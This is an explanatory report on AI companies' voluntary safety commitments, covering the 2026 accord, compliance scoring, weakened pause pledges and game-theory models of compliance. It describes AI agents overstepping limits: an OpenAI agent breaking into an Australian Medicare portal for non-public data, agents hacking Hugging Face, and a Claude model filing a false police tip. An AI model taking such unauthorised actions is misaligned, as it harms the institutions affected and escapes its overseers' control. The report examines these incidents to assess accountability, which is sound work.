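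Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". It creates no new legal requirements, and Duball found that the White House had announced no way of enforcing it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls it "nonbinding". Both descriptions can be true, since a company that ignores the accord has broken its word, but no court or agency can punish it for that alone.

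Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse AI. That would deal with criminals who use a company's model, but it wouldn't show whether the company had kept its promises. Duball points out that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission off his list.

According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The text sets no date or condition for this, and the companies' commitments don't depend on it.

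### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". In early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026), chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence.

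The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, took charge of a working group on the accord. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

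The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week, its leaders told AI companies that late notification, inadequate corrective action and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Stan also reports that, under the plans that followed, Michael was to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems.

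The task force's message added a duty to tell the government, which the accord's four layers lack. Under the accord, a company's internal team and auditor report to its own board. But without a time limit, such as 72 hours after discovery, a company can't know whether it is late in telling the government. The threat also had no new rule behind it, since the task force did not discuss new laws or regulations at its first meeting.

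A company might still take the warning seriously, because the task force's leaders held senior posts in intelligence and defence and the government had used export controls against Anthropic only four months earlier. The warning's weakness is that companies had to guess what the task force would do and which companies it would target.

### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and agreed one. The White House published the dates that evening through Rapid Response 47, one of its accounts on X. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company should do:

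| Due by | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety-monitoring team inside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a roadmap, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

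These dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January, journalists can ask each company for the name of its auditor and a copy of its roadmap, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The internal team is harder to judge, because a company could give a new title to people who already do the work. The board meeting is the weakest commitment, since a company that "aims" to hold one hasn't broken its word if the meeting is delayed.

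The companies also set no deadline for the auditor to finish, so hiring one doesn't guarantee a completed audit. Each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the company happy.

Companies also have to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards in place, so an auditor that starts on 31 December may have nothing to measure the company against until the end of January, unless it brings its own standards. If each company writes its own internal standards, two auditors could approve very different levels of safety.

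The pledges are voluntary, so a company that misses a date faces no set penalty. None of the deadlines had arrived by early December 2026. The last falls 12 days before the task force's 120-day period ends. That gives officials a short time to see what the companies have done before they settle the government's own approach.

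## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

Companies have kept some of their voluntary commitments and broken a few, but outsiders can't tell whether they kept many of the others. They have done best on steps that take little effort or help sell a product, such as describing what a new model can do. They have published much less about how they protect model weights. Eight of the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments still had no full safety framework a month after the deadline, and four leading developers have since weakened their promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

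### Scoring the White House commitments

The most detailed check covers the White House commitments of 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scores all 16 signatories on what they had made public by 31 December 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights becomes three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, has a programme for detecting disloyal insiders, and limits access to staff who need it.

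The researchers collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, policies and other documents, and used an AI search tool to find more. A company earned a point if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis didn't count. Two of the four authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, and then all four discussed the rest. They blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

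| Score | Indicators met, out of 30 | Companies |
|---:|---:|---|
| 83% | 25 | OpenAI |
| 80% | 24 | Anthropic |
| 77% | 23 | Google |
| 73% | 22 | Microsoft |
| 67% | 20 | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | 16 | IBM |
| 50% | 15 | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | 13 | Cohere |
| 37% | 11 | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | 4 | Apple |

On average, signatories had published evidence for about half of what they promised. The published paper, from the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, gives the average as 53.3% in its results section and 54% in its abstract. Other versions give 52% or 53%.

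The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The July group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fit the commitments better. Apple didn't sign until July 2024, so it had only about five months to publish evidence.

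Some of the results are encouraging. Every company described what its main model could do, though they would probably have done so anyway to attract customers. All except Apple listed uses for which the model was unsuitable, which is less obviously useful for sales. OpenAI and Anthropic red-teamed their models for every type of danger named in the commitments. They were also the only two to earn the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let a federal institute test their models.

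Companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights. Eleven scored zero, including Apple, Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme for insider threats. The average score is given as 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section. Only 17% fits the scores, because eleven zeros and five scores of at most two-thirds can't average more than 21%.

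Companies also did badly on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. They scored 34% on average, and eight scored zero. These zeros are more likely than most to reflect inaction rather than poor disclosure. Rewards for finding flaws only work if outsiders know about them, so a company that offered them would have good reason to advertise them.

Other points were too easy to earn. Four of the 30 indicators concern ways of marking or identifying AI-made audio and images, and the eight companies whose models produced neither got all four points automatically, which added 13 percentage points to their totals. The researchers also gave credit for good steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta, for instance, earned the child-protection point for partnering with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual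 exploitation.

### Broken promises and unreported ones

A low score in this study doesn't prove that a company broke its word, because the scores are based on public documents. If two companies protect their model weights equally well but only one publishes a page about it, only that one gets the points. A third company could earn the same points by publishing the same page without taking any of the precautions. Checking whether a company's claims are true would require access to its internal records and practices.

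A score of zero is stronger evidence of a broken promise for some commitments than for others. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a missing report is a failure to comply, assuming that the search was thorough and the commitment covered the model. Two of the five points OpenAI missed were for reporting its main model's limitations and appropriate uses. Silence about security is weaker evidence, because details of a company's defences could help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that each security indicator was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could have published more without much risk.

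The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The study has no measurements from before July 2023, so some of the best scorers may already have been doing what they promised. An earlier check by MIT Technology Review has the same limitation. A year after the first signing, the magazine asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, it found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing and public reporting. The two checks largely agree, though both rely on what companies say about themselves.

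### Ratings from 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, provides newer evidence in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public material and answers to a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

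These grades measure how good the reviewers think a company's safety practices are, not whether it has kept its promises. A company could keep a weak promise and still fail, or earn an A without having promised anything. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't work out why a company got its grade.

Changes between editions are still informative. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework and with rewards for reporting flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions.

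### Developers that never signed

The White House commitments have covered the four highest-ranked developers in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, since July 2023. The five ranked below them, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, never signed. The signatories' average of 53% therefore excludes the five developers that the institute's reviewers rated worst.

This shows how misleading a compliance rate can be when it leaves out the least careful developers. It doesn't show that signing made companies safer, since companies that already took safety seriously were probably more willing to sign, and most of the signatories were American.

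DeepSeek and Alibaba also did not join the Seoul commitments, so they have broken no promise by not publishing a safety framework. The reviewers thought Alibaba's rating largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the company's own initiative on safety.

### Missed deadlines after Seoul

Breaches of the Seoul commitments are easier to identify because safety frameworks were due by February 2025. In March 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed that twelve signatories had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, whose framework was still a draft.

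That is a reasonable result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered only three, so the deadline probably prompted several companies to write their own.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, as having failed to honour the commitment. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had a framework for AI that runs on devices. Four of the 20 joined after the Seoul summit and so had less time, but the six that had published nothing still had no framework on METR's list in December 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly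 Zhipu) to publish a full one.

More companies fail under a stricter test. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked whether the original 16 signatories had met every part of the promise and found that most had not, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta and xAI were among those that fell short, although both appear on METR's list of companies with frameworks. A company can publish a framework on time but omit some of the content it promised.

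### Frameworks too vague to test

The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay too high is a good example. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks as they stood that December:

| Conditions for halting | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
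| Development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Neither | Cohere |

Only six of the 20 signatories had a framework that covered both parts of the promise. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia also lacked capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. Without a threshold, there is no agreed point when a promise to act takes effect.

Even the fuller frameworks leave a lot to the company's judgement. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they say may be natural in such a young field. They also found many commitments so vague that an outsider couldn't predict what a company would do or determine whether it had kept its word. For example, OpenAI's framework allows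 the company to release a model with highly dangerous abilities once OpenAI itself decides that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Anthropic and G42 have done more than most developers to let others check whether they follow their safety frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that both have committed to hiring outside reviewers. It found that adherence often remained unclear for most developers.

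Vague wording also makes disputes about late safety reports hard to settle. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its model card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. The White House commitments that OpenAI signed called for a report if "current industry frontier" meant the best models of July 2023, which GPT-4.1 surpassed, but not if it meant the best models of April 2025.

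The White House changed the scope of the commitments for the companies that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues note that these commitments cover models more powerful than the company's own best model, instead of the industry's best. This scope includes more models from companies behind the frontier, but any of these companies could still release a cheaper, slightly weaker model every month without having to report on any of them.

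Access for testers raises a similar problem. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests can be faster, but some dangers take people weeks to find. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a minimum testing period, so a company that allowed three days had not clearly broken either.

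### Weaker promises to stop

Companies can also make their promises match their conduct by changing the promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approached their danger limits. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had covered both development and deployment. The institute's index didn't include the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

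OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. The new version tracks the risks of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It no longer tracks persuasion, such as large-scale political manipulation, which OpenAI said it would handle through its other policies. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do this only after confirming that the risks had changed, and that it would announce the decision and remain more protective than the rival.

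Parts of the revised framework are still demanding. At the highest danger level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it develops a model, even one it doesn't plan to release, because a model can be stolen or escape control before any customer uses it. The framework's weak point is that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews these risks. The institute's reviewers want OpenAI to remove that power.

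Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 2 already had an exception, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, further weakened the commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The company also promised regular public reports on risk. The Future of Life Institute praised the framework's commitments to outside audits, but asked Anthropic to reverse what it called the "walk-back" on pausing.

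Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a developer can't remove the danger by holding back alone. But a promise that depends on rivals offers little protection in a race. Suppose four companies each promise to stop unless a competitor keeps going. If a fifth company that never made the promise keeps going, the other four can continue without breaking theirs. Developers such as DeepSeek are already in the fifth company's position, because they haven't joined the commitments.

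Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, went further and said that companies now planned to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. This somewhat overstates what the revisions allow. OpenAI's, for instance, still requires safeguards before the release of a highly dangerous model. But the companies have weakened their pledge to stop even if their competitors carry on.

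It is debatable whether these revisions break the Seoul commitments. Signatories may change their approach if they publicly explain why, and OpenAI and Anthropic both gave reasons. But signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks, and that promise has no exception for competition. A company that relied on such an exception to release a model above its original threshold would struggle to argue that it had kept the promise.

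### How quickly companies reported the intrusions of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions on government websites, which tested how quickly the companies would tell those governments. The best-documented case is OpenAI's breach of a website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

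OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The main events were:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---:|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
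| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes the breach public | 97 |

ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese initially dated the breach to 18 July. The June date in the government's documents is more likely to be right, and it fits the "nearly three months" delay reported in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

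OpenAI couldn't have reported the breach in the first 54 days because it didn't yet know about it. The 29 days it took to tell Australia after finding the breach, in a review of billions of past test and training runs, are harder to excuse. Under a rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery, its report would have been due by 15 August at the latest and would have been at least 26 days late.

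The way OpenAI gave notice caused further delay. It emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public and described the problem as a "security vulnerability". The agency's staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. The government was slow too, taking nine days from the email to inform the prime minister's office and its own cybersecurity coordinator. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was also unacceptable.

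OpenAI did some things well. It found the breach before the Australian authorities did, reported it without a known legal order, explained the flaw, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Its review found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and the government agreed that no personal information was involved. The week before the breach became public, OpenAI also announced a new system for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation. But Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three government systems besides the portal were potentially compromised.

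Despite the criticism, it is hard to name a voluntary commitment that OpenAI broke. In 2023 it promised to share information about dangerous abilities with governments, but that promise was made to the White House and set no deadline, so it was too vague for the long delay to count as a breach. The 2026 accord, which includes a duty to prevent models from hacking in unintended ways, came five days after Albanese's announcement.

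Anthropic was also slow to detect and report a problem. In July 2026 its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on other real websites, some run by US government agencies, and suspended live internet access in all internal evaluations. That went further than any of its voluntary commitments required, but it came after the harm.

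A duty to report also depends on a company noticing what its agents do. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People familiar with the investigation told reporters that OpenAI didn't notice the break-in until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted (iTnews, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). If that account is right, even a strict reporting deadline that ran from discovery wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the attack while it was under way.

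### The reported request to pause cryptography research

Governments sometimes ask for restraint that no existing commitment covers. In late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, reportedly asked for such restraint in AI research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online banking and private messages secure.

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had themselves warned the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected. They hadn't broken the encryption in use but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China might steal the work, which makes the poor evidence on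 the security of model weights look more serious.

The New York Times described a narrower request, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The NSA reportedly asked the two companies to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

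The companies responded publicly on 5 December. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They said that they had:

- reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when;
- restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models;
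- begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks;
- brought forward the move of their own systems to safer encryption, to the first half of 2027.

The companies defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They did not mention a request to pause or announce a pause. Their response reads more like a polite refusal than agreement, but they could have paused some work without announcing it. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had.

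If they did refuse, this would be like declining to sign a commitment. They would have broken no promise, and they may have had good reasons to continue. Their early warning to the government is arguably the best example so far of a company sharing information about a dangerous ability, as the 2023 commitments called for. The warning gave the NSA time to urge the public to change encryption before anyone was known to have exploited the weaknesses.

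Even here, no one outside the companies and the government can check how quickly Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses. Both companies said they did so "promptly", but they declined to publish the exact timeline of the discoveries. There may be sound security reasons for that.

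## What decides whether a company keeps a rule it could ignore?

A company that cares only about money will keep a voluntary rule if keeping it costs less than breaking it. Its rivals' behaviour and the likelihood of a new law can both affect which option costs less. Economists have modelled these influences with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Real companies also have motives that most of the models omit, such as their founders' beliefs, and these don't always favour caution.

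### One company

Take a single company first, and treat what its rivals do as fixed. It complies when:

*cost of complying < (chance of detection × loss if caught) + direct benefit*

The loss from complying includes the staff and computing the company uses and any lead it loses while it waits. The loss if caught includes everything that follows from exposure, such as cancelled contracts or a new law. The direct benefit is what the company gains from the precaution even if nobody is watching.

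Suppose a rule asks a developer to test a new model for six weeks. The tests cost $20 million and the delay costs $60 million in sales, so complying costs $80 million. If the developer skips the tests, there is a 20% chance that the public finds out, which would cost the developer $300 million, so the expected loss is $60 million. The developer would also spend $30 million after release fixing faults that the tests would have revealed. Breaking the rule therefore costs $90 million on average, $10 million more than complying, so the developer runs the tests.

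Then a rival announces a better model, and the same delay would now cost $100 million in sales. Complying now costs $120 million in total, so the developer skips the tests, although neither the rule nor the developer's honesty has changed. Testing would be worthwhile again only if the chance of detection rose above 30%.

The condition fits much of the record on the 2023 White House commitments. Companies did well on steps that help sales and worst on protecting model weights, where outsiders can rarely spot a lapse. Vague wording also makes lapses harder to detect.

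The direct benefit of keeping a rule depends heavily on customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that buyers will pay more for a safer product only if they can tell which product is safer. Most buyers can't judge the safety of a complex AI model, and waiting to see which models fail could expose the public to serious harm.

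Business customers may have more influence. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells firms access to an AI system, and the firms bear safety-related costs when they use it. A safer system saves the firms money, so the provider can charge them more. Competition between the firms generally raises the provider's investment in safety. But customers pay to reduce their own losses, and many of the people an AI-assisted pandemic would kill aren't customers. The paper's main model also has only one provider, so it leaves out the race between developers.

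### Two companies in a race

Suppose two developers each choose whether to be careful or to rush. The table shows what one developer earns, in invented units. Its rival faces the same choices and payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Company rushes | 4 | 1 |

If the rival is careful, the company earns 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If the rival rushes, the company earns 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. Rushing earns more in both cases, so both companies rush and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful doesn't change the result if a company loses nothing by breaking it.

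A penalty can make a company keep a rule it could otherwise ignore. Suppose a company that rushes loses 2 if caught. With a 40% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.8, and rushing is still the better choice, earning 3.2 against a careful rival and 0.2 against a rushing one. With a 60% chance, the expected penalty is 1.2, and those earnings fall to 2.8 and −0.2. Being careful becomes the better choice once the chance of detection exceeds 50%.

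A company gains 1 by rushing in either column, so the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed 1 to deter it. A penalty of 10 would be enough with an 11% chance of detection, but a penalty of 0.5 would be too small even if inspectors caught every breach. Better checking and heavier penalties can therefore substitute for each other up to a point, but most voluntary rules for AI have included little of either.

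Companies that compete for years can also punish each other for rushing. Suppose each stays careful until its rival rushes, and then rushes in every later round. Rushing first earns 4 once and 1 per round afterwards, while staying careful earns 3 per round. Staying careful therefore earns at least as much overall if the chance of another round is at least one in three. This only works if each company can see what the other did. Askell and colleagues add that very fast progress would make the race more like a single round, with less chance to retaliate or build trust.

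*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes how competition between AI laboratories erodes their promises. Rivals that spend less on safety can undercut a laboratory that spends more, so when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

People behave somewhat like this in experiments. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, gives its rules. A safe choice advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Unsafe choices also earned more each round but added to the player's risk of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

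Fernández Domingos and Han concluded that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind can lead to unsafe development, as can a taste for risk. They suggest that policy should reduce competitive pressure as well as individual risk. However, the participants were not running AI companies, and each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player's winnings.

### The threat of a law

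A company may also follow a voluntary rule to avoid a stricter binding one. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) presents the standard model of this for pollution. Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and has a 40% chance of passing if the company refuses a voluntary rule. Refusing costs 40 on average, so the company will accept a voluntary rule that costs up to 40 if accepting it removes the threat of the law.

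That 40 may pay for more precautions under a voluntary rule than under the law. *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching notes based on Charles Kolstad's textbook *Environmental Economics*, assumes that a voluntary rule is cheaper to follow because the company can choose its own methods. If each precaution costs half as much, the company would accept 80% of those the law would have required. A government might reasonably prefer that to a 40% chance of getting all of them.

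Segerson and Miceli's 1997 working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, found that a higher chance of legislation generally leads to a stronger voluntary agreement. If the chance is high enough, the agreement can, but will not necessarily, reach the level that is best for society. Segerson's 2018 review of later research, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, notes that some scholars consider voluntary approaches most effective when combined with a strong threat of regulation.

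A company may accept a rule and later break it, and Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, includes this possibility in the model. Suppose the company above signs, and officials have a 50% chance of detecting a breach. If they detect one, they revive the law, which again has a 40% chance of passing. Breaking the rule then costs the company only 20 on average, so it would sign a rule that costs 30 and then break it. A threat that ends once companies have signed would have even less effect on what they do afterwards.

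A threat against a whole industry is also weaker for each company in it. If one developer's breach raises the chance of a law by only five percentage points, its expected loss is 5, not 40, and its rivals lose too. Segerson and Miceli found that this temptation to free-ride can make an agreement less likely. But in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) modelled an industry that faces a tax unless it meets a shared pollution target, and found that a sub-group of firms still has a reason to take part. Participation should be easier to sustain among a few frontier developers than among hundreds of factories, because the absence of a single large developer could bring on the law.

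Companies can weaken the threat of legislation by adopting their own policies first. In Fleckinger and Glachant's *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (2010), officials can spend effort to make a law more likely. Suppose the law would be worth 100 to the public, but a company's own policies already provide 30 of that. The law would add only 70, so officials have less reason to push for it, and the company can negotiate a weaker voluntary agreement. In this model, self-regulation leaves society worse off if officials then negotiate such an agreement, but better off if legislation is their only tool.

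That result depends on the order of events. Fleckinger and Glachant note that it is reversed in a 2003 model by Lyon and Maxwell, in which officials try for a tax first and offer a subsidised agreement if that fails. In AI, companies' voluntary policies may have made legislation easier to write, since California based much of its law on practices that the leading companies already claimed to follow. This is some evidence against the pessimistic version.

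### A government that rules legislation out

If companies become certain that no law will follow, their estimate of the chance of legislation falls from 40% to zero, and they will accept no cost to avoid it. They would still follow rules whose benefits to them cover the cost of compliance, or rules with some other penalty for a breach. Otherwise, the government could expect them to sign only promises they can keep at no cost or break without penalty.

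The US government came close to this position on the day of the 2026 accord. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson pledged "steady hands" but no legislation. The model predicts a modest accord in these conditions, and this one fits the prediction, since its signatories were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

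The threat remained, however. The accord mentions possible laws, states can pass their own, and a later president or Congress may disagree with the current approach. If companies put the chance of a comparable law at 5%, they would still accept a rule that costs up to 5. The export controls on Anthropic in June had also shown that the government could act without a new law. This may explain why companies agreed to dates for the accord in December even though no bill was close to passing.

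### When trust helps

More trust between rivals may not be enough to make them careful, though governments often hope it will be. Suppose a company in the two-company example thinks its rival will be careful with probability *t*. The company earns 3*t* on average by being careful and 4*t* + (1 − *t*), or 3*t* + 1, by rushing. Rushing therefore earns 1 more, even if the company trusts its rival completely.

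Askell and colleagues use a general version of this calculation to identify five things that make cooperation likelier:

- confidence that others will cooperate;
- a larger gain when everyone cooperates;
- a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone;
- a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival;
- a larger loss when nobody cooperates.

Changing the payoffs can make trust useful. Suppose customers start to avoid companies that rush while others are careful, so that rushing against a careful rival earns 2 instead of 4. Rushing then earns 1 + *t* on average and care earns 3*t*, so care is the better choice if the company thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. Public audits or shared research could then help, since each company wants to be careful if it expects the other to be.

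Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, because a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. They also treat care as a yes-or-no choice that rivals can recognise, but real companies can be careful to different degrees and may disagree about whether one of them has broken an unclear agreement.

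### Why small groups do better

LaCroix and Mohseni's *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) examines when people in AI research would follow ethical guidelines that nobody enforces. It simulates a population of 100, divided into groups of up to 20. Members who cooperate give up part of what they own. If too few in a group cooperate, everyone in it risks losing part of what they have left. Members tend to copy others who are doing better, and occasionally change their behavior at random.

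Cooperation spread more easily when it required little sacrifice, when groups were small, and when people thought failure was likely and would cause large losses. Group size matters because one member of a large group rarely decides whether it succeeds. If cooperating takes 10% of what a member owns, and members of a failed group lose 50% on average, a self-interested member gains from cooperating only if there is more than a 20% chance that its contribution will make the difference between failure and success. That chance is plausible in a group of four but very unlikely in a group of a thousand.

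This is encouraging for frontier AI, where only a few companies have to cooperate. LaCroix and Mohseni also recommend letting participants join one policy at a time, because each extra demand in a package gives someone a reason to refuse the whole package. If they are right, the White House might have got more signatories in 2023 by offering its eight commitments separately, though companies could then have skipped the expensive ones.

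In the model, everyone who says they will cooperate does so, so it explains little about broken promises. LaCroix and Mohseni acknowledge that promises that are easy to make can be dishonest. Making a commitment less burdensome may therefore produce more signatures without much more safety, especially if the easiest way to do so is to ask for less.

### Punishing only companies that sign

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a model centred on broken promises. Two developers race for a prize *B*, which is much larger than anything they earn along the way. A careful developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. A careless one skips them and moves at speed *s*, but has a probability *p* of a disaster that destroys its winnings.

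If both are careful, each expects half the prize, *B*/2. If both are careless, they reach it *s* times as fast, so over the same period each expects (1 − *p*)*sB*/2. The two companies are jointly better off being careful when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But a careless company that faces a careful one takes the whole prize, which makes carelessness tempting until *p* reaches about 1 − 1/(3*s*). If careless developers move 1.5 times as fast, the results are:

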